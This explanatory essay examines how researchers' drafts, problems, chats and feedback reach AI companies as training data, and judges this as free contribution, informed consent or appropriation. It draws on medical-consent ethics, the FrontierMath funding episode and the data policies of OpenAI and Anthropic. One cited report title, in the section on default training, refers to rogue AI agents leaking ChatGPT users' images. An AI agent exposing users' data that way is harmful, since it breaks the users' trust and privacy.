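# Researchers' Work as AI Training Data: Free Contribution, Informed Consent and Appropriation

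## How does researchers' work reach AI companies?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models on very large amounts of text, and researchers wrote much of the technical part. The best-known examples are published papers, books and code. Since chatbots became common at the end of 2022, researchers have also been sending AI companies material that hardly anyone else has seen: draft papers, half-finished proofs, analysis scripts, and questions that could reveal to a rival what they are working on. They share this material to get help from AI assistants (chatbots or coding agents such as ChatGPT, Codex or Claude), which cannot find the gap in a proof, for example, unless the researcher provides the proof.

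Some of this material trains later models, and people disagree about how to describe that. It may be a free contribution, which a researcher gives willingly and without expecting anything in return. It may rest on informed consent, meaning that the researcher agreed voluntarily after learning and understanding what the company would do. Or it may be appropriation, meaning that the company takes or uses the work without the permission, credit or return it owes. The dispute became very public in the autumn of 2026, when the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work that he and a collaborator had done in Codex contributed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a major problem about fluid flow. OpenAI answered that their recent activity could not have contributed, as Research POP recounts in *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026).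 That dispute concerns private conversations. The mathematicians' published papers reach OpenAI by other routes and under other permissions, so it helps to consider the routes separately.

### Five routes

| Route | Who gave permission | For what | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code that companies gather from the web | The author agreed to publish; usually nobody asked about training | Reading, plus any reuse that an open licence allows | Yes |
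| Papers and books that publishers license to AI companies | The publisher, using rights the author signed over | The uses in the contract between publisher and AI company | Yes, though often behind a paywall |
| Drafts, questions and code that researchers type into AI assistants | The user, by accepting the terms and keeping or changing the settings | Answering; also training, on some accounts and settings | Often not |
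| Ratings and feedback on answers | The user who clicks or writes | Improving the product, which may include training on the rated conversation | No |
| Problems and solutions that researchers write for AI companies by invitation or for pay | The writer, by accepting an invitation or contract | Testing or training models, as agreed | Usually not |

Web collection is the oldest of these routes and the largest by volume. A program visits web pages and copies what it finds, including preprints, personal homepages and code repositories. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) describes generative AI as relying on terabytes of text from the internet. One terabyte can hold the plain text of about two million books. At that scale nobody contacts individual authors, and their permission, if any, comes from their decision to publish.

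Licensing gives AI companies text that web crawlers may not be able to get, such as paywalled articles. Publishers can sell access because authors commonly sign over copyright or broad rights when a paper is accepted. An author may therefore have signed the agreement that makes the sale possible without ever agreeing specifically to AI training.

A specialist's feedback can be the most skilled part of a conversation with an AI system, though feedback may also be just a thumbs-up or a line of complaint. A mathematician who marks an answer as wrong and explains which step fails supplies both an error and its correction, a pairing that journals rarely publish. Feedback can also be subject to separate rules on training. Research POP relays advice to check for exceptions covering feedback and safety review even when a user has switched training off.

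Researchers also write material specially for testing or training AI models, and much of what is publicly known about this work concerns test questions. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts designed so that a web search would not give the answer. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), experts at first scored 65% on it and GPT-4 scored 39%; by January 2026 the company reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the set's "Diamond" version. Once models can answer nearly every question in a set, it no longer separates good models from better ones, and somebody has to write harder questions. Testing a model on a question leaves the model unchanged, while training on the question changes the model and spoils the question as a test. A person who writes problems for an AI company therefore has a practical reason to ask whether the company plans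 to use them for testing or training.

The same work can also reach a company by more than one route. Suppose a physicist pastes a draft into an assistant in March and posts it as a preprint in June, and a crawler copies the preprint in July. If a model produces the paper's central idea in December, the idea could have come from the chat or from the crawled copy. The model could also have looked the paper up just before answering, or reached the same idea from older literature.

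### What training does

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, a huge collection of numbers. Training adjusts the weights using data, so the data affects the model's later outputs.

The first stage is pretraining. If a paper in the collection contains the phrase "the solution stays bounded for all time", the training program gives the model everything up to "all" and checks what probability it assigned to "time". The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and certainty about the right word would give zero. For every weight, the program works out which way a tiny change would reduce the penalty, and makes the change. In practice it does this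 for many passages at once and repeats it across the whole collection. Nobody tells the model what a bounded solution is, but it gets better at predicting mathematical prose, and doing that well requires a fair amount of mathematics.

A single paper usually has little effect on a model's weights, but text that appears many times in the training data can have a much larger effect. The model may even memorise a passage closely enough to reproduce it.

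Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is a different skill from answering questions helpfully. Companies then shape its behaviour in later stages, called post-training, using examples of good answers, ratings of which answers people prefer, and tasks whose answers a computer can check. For the checkable tasks, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks each final answer or runs the code, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI credits rewarding models this way with part of the improvement in mathematics and coding.

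The value of a researcher's contribution depends partly on where in training it is used. In pretraining, a page of text is a tiny fraction of terabytes of data. In post-training, a company can reuse one well-posed problem with a checkable answer many times, and it doesn't need the researcher's prose. The length of a contribution is therefore a poor guide to its value. Text from the web and from publishers generally goes into pretraining, while ratings and commissioned problems go into post-training. Conversations with assistants could go into either, where the terms permit it.

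### Answering from a text and training on it

When a researcher pastes a draft into an assistant, the draft becomes part of the input for that conversation. The model can summarise it, correct it or extend its argument without any change to its weights, so another user who opens a new conversation a minute later gets a model the draft has not altered.

Many assistants can search the web or query a database while they work, and the documents they fetch don't change the model's weights either. In GeneTuring, a 2025 test of 1,600 genomics questions that OpenAI describes, the strongest results came from a general-purpose model with direct access to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. An assistant that discusses last week's preprint probably looked it up, so its answer isn't evidence that it was trained on the preprint. Some assistants also keep notes from a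 user's earlier conversations and add them to that user's later ones. This can feel as if the model has learned something, but its weights stay the same.

Training on a conversation happens separately from the conversation itself. The company keeps a record of the exchange for some period, and its staff may later add that record to the data for a new model, either as it is or with names and account details removed but the intellectual content intact. Only then can the draft affect the answers other people get. This may happen weeks or months after the conversation, without the user present. Research POP points out that deleting the conversation in the meantime may not erase every copy at once.

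Besides answering users and training models, a company can analyse many conversations together to see what people use the product for or to look for abuse. A promise not to train does not necessarily rule this out, because agreements may treat analysis, retention and human review separately. In an article in *Science*, summarised by Research POP, Tom Howarth raised the possibility that such analysis could show which scientific problems are attracting attention and where people are stuck, even if no manuscript leaked. He had no evidence that any company had used it that way.

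### How much researchers tell AI assistants

Outsiders cannot count the unpublished ideas that pass through AI assistants, so the figures come from the companies. In January 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 1.3 million people were sending ChatGPT nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, up from 5.7 million messages a year earlier. The company counted a message as advanced if it was research-oriented and needed graduate-level knowledge to answer, so the total includes students and engineers as well as working scientists.

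In November, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looked more closely at academic scientists, studying 1,819 people on ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan that gives academics free access. They sent 580,186 scientific messages between 20 August and 22 September, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). That is about 320 per person, or nine a day, although a few heavy users may well have raised the average. Software sorted the messages by research activity. The team saw the labels but did not read the messages or ChatGPT's replies, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The team also surveyed 251 of the participants.

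Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The finding most relevant to consent is that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* summary page. This figure includes only scientists who sent at least three such messages during the study. 智东西 reports that in about 35% of these messages the scientist supplied a specific question and wanted help with it, in about 36% the scientist asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, and in about 23% the scientist asked it to suggest research questions. The software could not classify the rest. By these figures, the scientist supplied the question or idea in roughly seven out of ten of these messages, so scientists gave ChatGPT ideas more often than they asked it for them.

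Scientists also enter other people's work into ChatGPT. More than a quarter of them used it to assess manuscripts, as 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage. When the manuscript is a colleague's submission under peer review, the person who accepts the terms of service did not write it. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik called this practice worrying, and many journals restrict or forbid it.

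The participants applied for the plan, which OpenAI offered at selected institutions, according to its launch announcement, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. They were presumably keener on AI than their colleagues, so I expect 68% is too high for scientists in general.

The count also leaves out whatever the same people typed into other companies' assistants, which biases it in the opposite direction. Machine sorting protected the scientists' privacy, but it also meant nobody could check the labels by hand, as 许 notes. All three authors have paid ties to OpenAI.

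A more important limit is that the study measures how much scientists disclose to an assistant but cannot show how much of that reaches a later model. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the company does not by default train its models on data that participants share through the plan. The company still learned what its users were doing with their research, so the study is also a small example of analysis without training. Other accounts have other defaults and settings.

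The other large companies report similarly routine use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models, only some of them scientific, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use some form of AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saves them almost seven hours a week. Scientists on OpenAI's plan estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates because they are people's guesses about their own productivity. Still, a scientist who believes them will be reluctant to stop using AI.

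### Three questions for each route

For any route, the first question is whether someone gave permission and had the authority to give it. A researcher who signs a contract to write problems clearly did. For scraped preprints, people disagree about whether publishing a paper already permits training on it. A publisher may have the legal right to license a book even if its author would have refused. A scientist who pastes a joint draft into an AI tool accepts the terms on behalf of co-authors who may not know.

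The next question is whether the person understood what they were permitting. Even a contract doesn't guarantee this. If a mathematician believes that a problem will only be used to test a model, and the company trains on it, the mathematician gave permission only for testing. Understanding is weakest where permission takes the least effort, as with a default setting or a thumbs-up.

The remaining question is whether the company owes credit or some other return. The most obvious return is payment, but it could also be free access, a citation, an acknowledgement or the open release of the resulting model. Answering the other two questions does not answer this one. Scholars quote one another's published theorems without asking and still owe a citation, and a researcher who knowingly lets a company train on her chats may reasonably expect to be named if a later model's proof depends on her lemma.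 Somebody else might permit the same use with full understanding and want nothing in return, which would clearly be a free contribution.

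## What makes a contribution free and informed?

Most of the theory of consent comes from doctors and medical researchers, who have argued about it for much longer than AI companies have. In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission on the ethics of research involving people. Its members had in mind abuses such as Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers watched syphilis run its course in poor Black men while withholding an effective treatment. In the Belmont Report (1979), the commission concluded that respecting people means letting them choose what happens to them. It considered a choice valid only if people have enough information, understand it, and choose voluntarily, free from coercion and undue influence.

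Informed consent matters for a mathematician who writes problems for an AI company, even though the work does nothing to the mathematician's body. Some reasons for requiring consent do concern the body, but philosophers also defend it as a way to protect health, respect autonomy, and prevent abuses such as deceit and exploitation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. The last reason easily applies outside medicine. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill writes that buying a train ticket or taking clothes to the cleaners is acceptable only if everyone takes part willingly and knows how the others' actions will affect them. She thinks consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person who gave it, and a contract to write mathematics problems needs that assurance too.

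### Agreeing and authorising

Writers on consent usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. On the simplest definition, a person gives informed consent when all five are present. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, thought this worked better as a checklist for hospitals than as a definition. A doctor who needs an operation, for example, may already understand it without any disclosure. Agreement can also fall short of consent. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal doesn't give the principal permission.

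Their own definition has four conditions. The person must act with substantial understanding, be substantially free of other people's control, act intentionally, and authorise someone else to do something. Authorising someone means using your own right or power to let them act, and taking on some responsibility for what they do. Some mathematicians worry that more capable AI will be dangerous. If one of them authorises a company to use her problems to build better models, she shares some responsibility for those models, and she may not want that responsibility even if the pay is good.

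Faden and Beauchamp describe a second kind of consent, effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules regardless of the person's state of mind. They imagine a nineteen-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin. Carol has thought about this for years and understands it fully, but in her state nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery, so her consent is not effective even though she has authorised the operation.

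With AI, when legal validity and understanding don't match, the consent is usually legally valid but poorly informed. A researcher can sign a contract or click to accept a chatbot's terms of service with little idea what the agreement permits, and it can still be legally effective. Competence is seldom in doubt, because researchers are capable adults.

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer object that Faden and Beauchamp's standard is too demanding because it stops people from agreeing to things they only partly understand, even when agreeing would fit their own preferences. Miller and Wertheimer focus instead on whether the other side behaved fairly. Suppose an AI company explains its plans clearly in half a page, and a physicist signs without reading it. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, the physicist hasn't given informed consent. On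 the fair transaction model he probably has, because the company explained its plans clearly and he chose not to read the explanation.

I find the fair transaction model more practical for contracts between professionals, since a company can't know what a contributor is thinking. But the model still requires a fair explanation, so a company that left out something important can't rely on it.

### Consent to uses nobody has thought of yet

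O'Neill's main objection to consent procedures is about logic. People consent to an action under some description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to whatever else is true of the action. Her example is Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their children and later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic.

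The same gap can arise in AI work. Someone who agrees that a company may use a problem "to evaluate our models" hasn't agreed to let it choose between two training methods by checking which one does better on the problem. An engineer might see this as ordinary evaluation, while the contributor may never have thought about it.

O'Neill argues that longer consent forms often make things worse. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she observes that people already face more fine print than they have time for, and that even scientifically trained people struggle with complex data systems. She is equally wary of inferring consent from silence, since people may stay silent because they didn't notice, didn't understand, or thought objecting would put them at a disadvantage. She recommends a short, accurate explanation, with easy ways to get more detail and to withdraw.

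Withdrawal is harder with AI than with most medical research. O'Neill notes that a patient can stop chemotherapy but can't have an appendix put back, and training a model is more like removing an appendix. A company can leave a problem out of its next training run, but it can't simply remove the problem's effect from a model already trained on it. Contributors therefore need the explanation before training, when they can still keep their work out of the model by refusing.

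The hardest case is broad consent, meaning agreement to a wide range of future uses that nobody can yet list. Medical researchers rely on it because a blood sample may stay useful for decades, and going back to every donor for each new study would be slow or impossible. Ordinary people seem to accept broad consent, though they prefer specific consent. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, an experiment published in 2026, about 220 people judged whether a woman called Jane had validly consented to give her eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, the average score was 6.49 for consent based on specific information, 5.79 for broad information and 4.87 for no information. The participants were judging an imaginary donor, though, and might be stricter about their own eggs.

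O'Neill accepts broad consent for later studies that use anonymised medical data, provided there are proper safeguards, partly because anonymous donors are unlikely to be harmed. But while patients usually want to be anonymous, a mathematician with a new idea wants her name attached to it. When a company removes researchers' names from their contributions, it protects their privacy but also makes it harder to credit them. Anonymity is therefore a weaker justification for broad consent to the use of ideas than to the use of medical data.

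### John Moore's spleen

John Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, a rare cancer, and in October 1976 his doctor at the UCLA Medical Center, David Golde, advised him to have his spleen removed. Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation, Golde arranged for part of the spleen to go to a research unit without telling Moore. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles at Golde's direction to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, believing that his health required it. When he asked whether the samples had commercial value, he was told they had none.

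Golde had meanwhile used Moore's cells to establish a cell line, a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. The university patented it. Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. A drug company later added $110,000.

These are Moore's allegations. The Supreme Court of California, in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), had to assume they were true to decide whether he had a case. The operation he agreed to seems to have been medically sound. His blood returned to normal within days and the disease stayed in remission until 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *John Moore, 56; Sued to Share Profits From His Cells*.

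The court nevertheless held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgment, because a reasonable patient would want to know about it. Golde argued that research on cells already outside the body couldn't harm the patient. The judges replied that this was true only if the doctor had no research plans when he recommended the procedure, since such plans might have influenced his advice.

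Moore also claimed conversion, the legal term for treating someone else's property as your own, but the majority refused to extend it to his cells. It reasoned in part that the patented cell line was the researchers' invention and distinct from the cells they took. The majority also feared that property claims would discourage medical research. Moore later settled the rest of the case and died in 2001 without having won a share of the profits in court.

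An AI company could use both parts of this ruling. It could call its model a product of its own engineering, distinct from the texts used to train it, much as the majority described the cell line. It could also point out that Golde had a duty because he was Moore's doctor, and that the court found no such duty of their own for the university and the drug company, which were not his doctors. A researcher can't normally rely on an AI company for a doctor's loyalty. The ethical point doesn't depend on that relationship, though, because Moore, like most people, would have wanted to know that the person asking for his samples stood to make money from them.

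### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in and around the Grand Canyon, and many of them have diabetes. In the early 1990s about 200 members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research, but the consent form described a broader study of the causes of behavioural and medical disorders.

Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding, and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. Some members of the tribe found the migration research especially offensive because the tribe's tradition places its origin in the canyon. Members learned of these uses in 2003, after one of them, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

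The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and return the remaining blood. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the original project, maintained that the donors had consented to wider research. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether they had.

The form covered behavioural disorders, so a lawyer could argue that it allowed the schizophrenia research. But the researchers had come to a community worried about diabetes, and people naturally read the form with that in mind. A phone call before the schizophrenia study or a letter asking the tribal council about the migration work might have solved this, but better wording alone would not have. The researchers knew which community to ask, so they couldn't claim that the donors were impossible to find.

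The later studies took no more blood and caused no physical injury, but the donors lost control over what their contribution helped other people to say, including about them. Although a theorem is rarely as personal as blood, researchers who object to the use of their work in AI often have a similar complaint.

### FrontierMath: who knew about OpenAI?

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that may each take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, paid more than 60 mathematicians to help write it in 2024. Because a leaked problem could end up in training data, contributors signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email problems or use online editors such as Overleaf.

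In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the post, most contributors had believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the tests. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after the complaint, explained that OpenAI had in fact commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but couldn't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

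| When | What contributors and the public could learn |
|---|---|
| During the writing, 2024 | Epoch told some contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming it. Many heard nothing about this. |
| November 2024 | Epoch announced FrontierMath and did not mention OpenAI. |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. |
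| January 2025 | After the LessWrong post, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and then that OpenAI owned them. |

According to the contractor's post, Epoch didn't write to its contributors even on 20 December, and some of the paper's named authors may not have known who funded it.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, writing that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying or what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Epoch later gave a slightly different account, saying it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So OpenAI's secrecy explains why nobody heard its name, but many contributors didn't know there was a sponsor at all because Epoch was inconsistent in telling them.

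Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. There are reasons to believe it. OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath a strongly held-out test, and a company that trains on its own test can no longer tell how good its model is. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3 and had received no answer by publication.

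Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise, and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. Someone replied, rightly it seems to me, that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

Another objection was that a company that promises not to train on test problems can still get much of their value. It can run them on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever design scores best, which speeds up its work. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, though Glazer said that it used the problems to evaluate o3 internally. Some contributors apparently thought they were helping the world notice dangerous abilities in AI, and this use would be close to the opposite of what they intended.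 Another commenter argued that the public benefit of measuring AI probably outweighed any acceleration. But the contributors could have weighed that for themselves only if they had known how the problems might be used.

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's privileged access. Her account is second-hand and covers a small fraction of the contributors, but it is enough to show that the information mattered to some of them, which is the same test the California court applied to Golde's interests.

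The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold information in some studies, such as when knowing the hypothesis would change how people behave. It required that the withholding be truly necessary and not merely convenient for the investigator. The rule didn't bind Epoch, because FrontierMath's contributors were contractors and not research subjects, but its reasoning fits the case very well. Protecting the test required keeping the problems secret but not the sponsor, since a mathematician who knew that OpenAI was paying could have written the same problem.

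Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start, and its public pages now do so. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch alone owns a newer collection of unsolved questions, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It pays mathematicians for their work and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Anyone can buy access, but OpenAI was the only customer as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A mathematician who dislikes OpenAI might be no happier with this arrangement, but can now read about it and decline to contribute.

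### Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, asked the public for hard questions for an exam. FrontierMath contributors were working under nondisclosure agreements at the time. Anyone could submit a question in any academic subject, and it went forward only if leading AI models failed to answer it. The $500,000 prize fund offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone whose question was included in the exam could be a co-author of the paper.

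Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the final exam, which had 2,500 questions. There were at most 550 prizes, so the great majority of the questions earned no money. The people who wrote those questions got their names on a widely read paper and presumably enjoyed writing them. Contributors could know in advance who the organisers were and that most of the questions would become public so that anyone could test a model on them.

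This comes much closer to informed consent than FrontierMath did, but the consent is still partly broad, because once a question is public, its author can't control which companies use it or how. The organisers kept some questions private to detect models that had simply learned the public ones, which also shows that they didn't expect a polite request to be enough. A contributor who wanted to help test AI but strongly opposed helping to train it was taking a risk, though a thoughtful person could see it.

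Authorship can be worth more to an academic than a $500 payment. It may count towards a job for a junior researcher. It also gives credit in a form researchers already recognise, and it doesn't depend on the company remembering later who contributed what.

### Experts for hire

By 2025, writing hard problems for AI had become paid work. The original FrontierMath problems paid $300 to $1,000 each, depending on quality, according to job advertisements collected by a LessWrong commenter. A mathematician who spent two eight-hour days writing and checking one problem would have earned about $19 to $63 an hour.

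The next and hardest tier paid far more. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, since an AI company might scan ordinary email and accidentally train on it. In the spring of 2025, thirty of them met in Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia posed what he considered a good doctoral-level open question, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. The group found ten questions that the model couldn't solve. Under these terms, a mathematician earned no reward for a problem the model solved, however long it had taken to write.

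The jump in pay shows what a sponsor was willing to spend on a good problem, which the early contributors might have liked to know when they agreed on a price. It doesn't show that they were underpaid, because the later problems were much harder.

Much of the other work goes through firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit specialists to write problems, grade answers and correct a model's reasoning. Mercor said in late 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. These firms often give projects code names and don't tell contractors which AI company is the client. This resembles the FrontierMath problem, with the important difference that these contractors generally know that there is a client, that it builds AI, and that their work may well go into training.

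Faden and Beauchamp think a patient can knowingly authorise a doctor to make all the decisions, and that the patient has then given informed consent to an unusual arrangement. By the same reasoning, a chemist can knowingly agree to work for an unnamed AI company. She can ask for more money because the company is unnamed, or refuse because it might be one she would never help. Many FrontierMath contributors couldn't do either, because they didn't know an AI company was involved.

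### Gifts, sales and hidden beneficiaries

Now we can separate some things that tend to run together when people talk about "contributing" to AI.

Someone who gives a gift wants a particular person or cause to have it and asks for nothing back. If I donate books to a village library and later learn that a property developer owns the library and is selling the books, I will not feel that I gave the developer a gift. Similarly, a researcher who submits questions to a public AI exam for the good of science contributes freely only if the questions go roughly where she thinks they are going.

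In a sale the motive matters less. A mathematician who wants $1,000 for a problem, gets it and doesn't care what happens next has little to complain about, even if the buyer makes a fortune. It would be odd to call this appropriation, because the buyer got permission and paid the agreed price, and a seller who wanted her name on the problem could have asked for that too.

Hidden buyers are quite common in business. A company that wants to build a theme park will often buy the land through agents, because the price would rise sharply if the farmers knew who was buying. The farmers agreed to a price and received it. Somebody could defend FrontierMath in the same way, and add that anyone who writes a test for AI models must expect AI companies to be interested in it.

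The defence works for contributors who only wanted the money, though they might have charged more had they known, but it fails for the others. Writing a problem for an independent test is partly a sale and partly a contribution to a public good, and some people accept modest pay because they believe in the purpose. For them, who owned the problems was part of what they agreed to. Expecting AI companies to test their models on the problems is different from expecting one of those companies to have the answers. I think these contributors sold their problems to Epoch and never knowingly contributed anything to OpenAI.

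The consent was defective, but the harm was probably modest. Contributors got paid, Epoch apologised, and there is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. "Appropriation" seems too strong for the whole affair, but it might fit the case of a contributor who would have refused, if OpenAI used that person's problem to improve its models.

### Can someone with an insecure job consent freely?

Many of the people who could write these problems are doctoral students or postdocs on short contracts. They may have rent to pay and no job lined up for next year. One could argue that someone in this position can't really refuse an AI company's money, so their agreement isn't voluntary.

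The Belmont commission's definitions give this limited support. Coercion is a deliberate threat of harm, and an AI company that offers paid work isn't threatening anyone. Undue influence means an excessive or improper reward, and a few hundred dollars for a day or two of skilled work is hardly excessive. The commission added that an ordinary inducement can become undue when the person is especially vulnerable. A postdoc is less vulnerable than a prisoner or a very sick patient, but may find it hard to refuse if their supervisor has a contract with the AI company and suggests taking part. That pressure comes from the supervisor, and the university could do something about it.

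The usual reply is that a fair offer widens people's choices. Before the offer, the postdoc could teach an extra class or tutor schoolchildren. Now she can also write problems for an AI company, and if she doesn't like it she can go back to tutoring. Refusing to hire her because she needs the money would be insulting and leave her worse off. The commission saw the same difficulty with prisoners. It didn't want researchers to exploit them, but it also didn't want to deprive them of the chance to volunteer.

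I think this reply is mostly right about voluntariness, but it depends a lot on the word "fair". A person can freely accept a bad deal because the alternatives are worse. If an insecure job market lets companies buy expert problems very cheaply, the trouble is the price rather than a lack of consent, so better consent forms won't fix it. Higher pay, authorship, or contracts that let people compare rates would help. The problems often need to be kept secret, but secrecy about pay mainly helps the buyer.

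The reply also applies to only one person at a time. Suppose that fifty mathematicians each earn a few thousand dollars by writing problems, and that the resulting models then do some of the work that universities used to hire young mathematicians to do. Each of the fifty made a sensible choice, because the company would have hired somebody else if they had refused. But as a group, they and many colleagues who never received an offer may end up with fewer choices than they had at the start. Informed consent was designed to protect individuals from deception and pressure, not to settle whether a whole profession should sell its work. Mathematicians would have to decide that together, for example through their professional societies.

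## What do users of AI assistants agree to?

A mathematician who writes problems for Epoch AI signs a contract for that job. One who asks ChatGPT to check a lemma has instead accepted standard terms, usually once, when she opened her account, and those terms cover everything she types afterwards. Such terms may allow a company to train on a person's data only if the person agrees (opt-in) or unless the person refuses (opt-out).

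AI developers usually train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and the policies often left out essential information. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still trained on chats by default.

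### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The main rules are in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and each company adds details elsewhere. Late in 2026 they came to roughly this:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user turns the setting off; new users choose at sign-up |
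| Business, university and API accounts (the API lets other software use the model) | No training unless the organisation opts in | No training by default, except on feedback and bug reports |
| What opting out covers | New conversations; Codex has a separate control for "full environments" | New and stored chats, except those that safety systems flag |
| Chats from before the opt-out | No promise to leave them out | Left out of future training, but not of training already under way |
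| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | The same |
| Storage | Erases deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years if training is on, 30 days if it is off; longer for flagged chats |
| Can people read chats? | Yes, for safety, support and legal reasons, and to improve models unless the user opts out | Yes, including to improve models |

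Suppose a topologist uses a personal account for a year, pastes in most of a paper, and then opts out of training. OpenAI promises to exclude only her new conversations from training. Anthropic promises to stop using her stored chats in future training as well (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*). Opting out at either company does not affect a model that has already trained on the paper.

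Deleting the chats may not help much either. OpenAI exempts chats from deletion if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account. Those chats could still contain the topologist's theorem, without her name on it.

The feedback buttons are easier to overlook. If she opts out and later gives a thumbs-down to one bad answer, the whole conversation may go into training, including the draft she pasted at the top. There is a reasonable case for this, because a rating is useless without the answer it refers to. But few people would expect a thumbs-down to override a privacy setting, and OpenAI could easily add a short warning when users click. OpenAI's March 2026 version of the page didn't mention this exception and a later version does, though the practice may have started before the page mentioned it.

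Organisations can deal with the problem for all their users at once. According to Anthropic's rules for business customers, the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A university could do this as soon as it buys such a plan.

Coding agents can expose more of a researcher's work because they operate inside a whole project. OpenAI has a separate Codex control for training on "full environments", presumably the files an agent works among as well as the messages. Changing the ChatGPT settings doesn't change this control, so a computational physicist who has opted out in ChatGPT would need to check Codex too.

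When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as a possible breach of its rules, the company may use the conversation to improve those systems and for safety research, even if the user has opted out. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it can keep the conversation for two years and the safety scores for seven. Virologists and computer-security researchers are probably more likely to have conversations flagged than number theorists.

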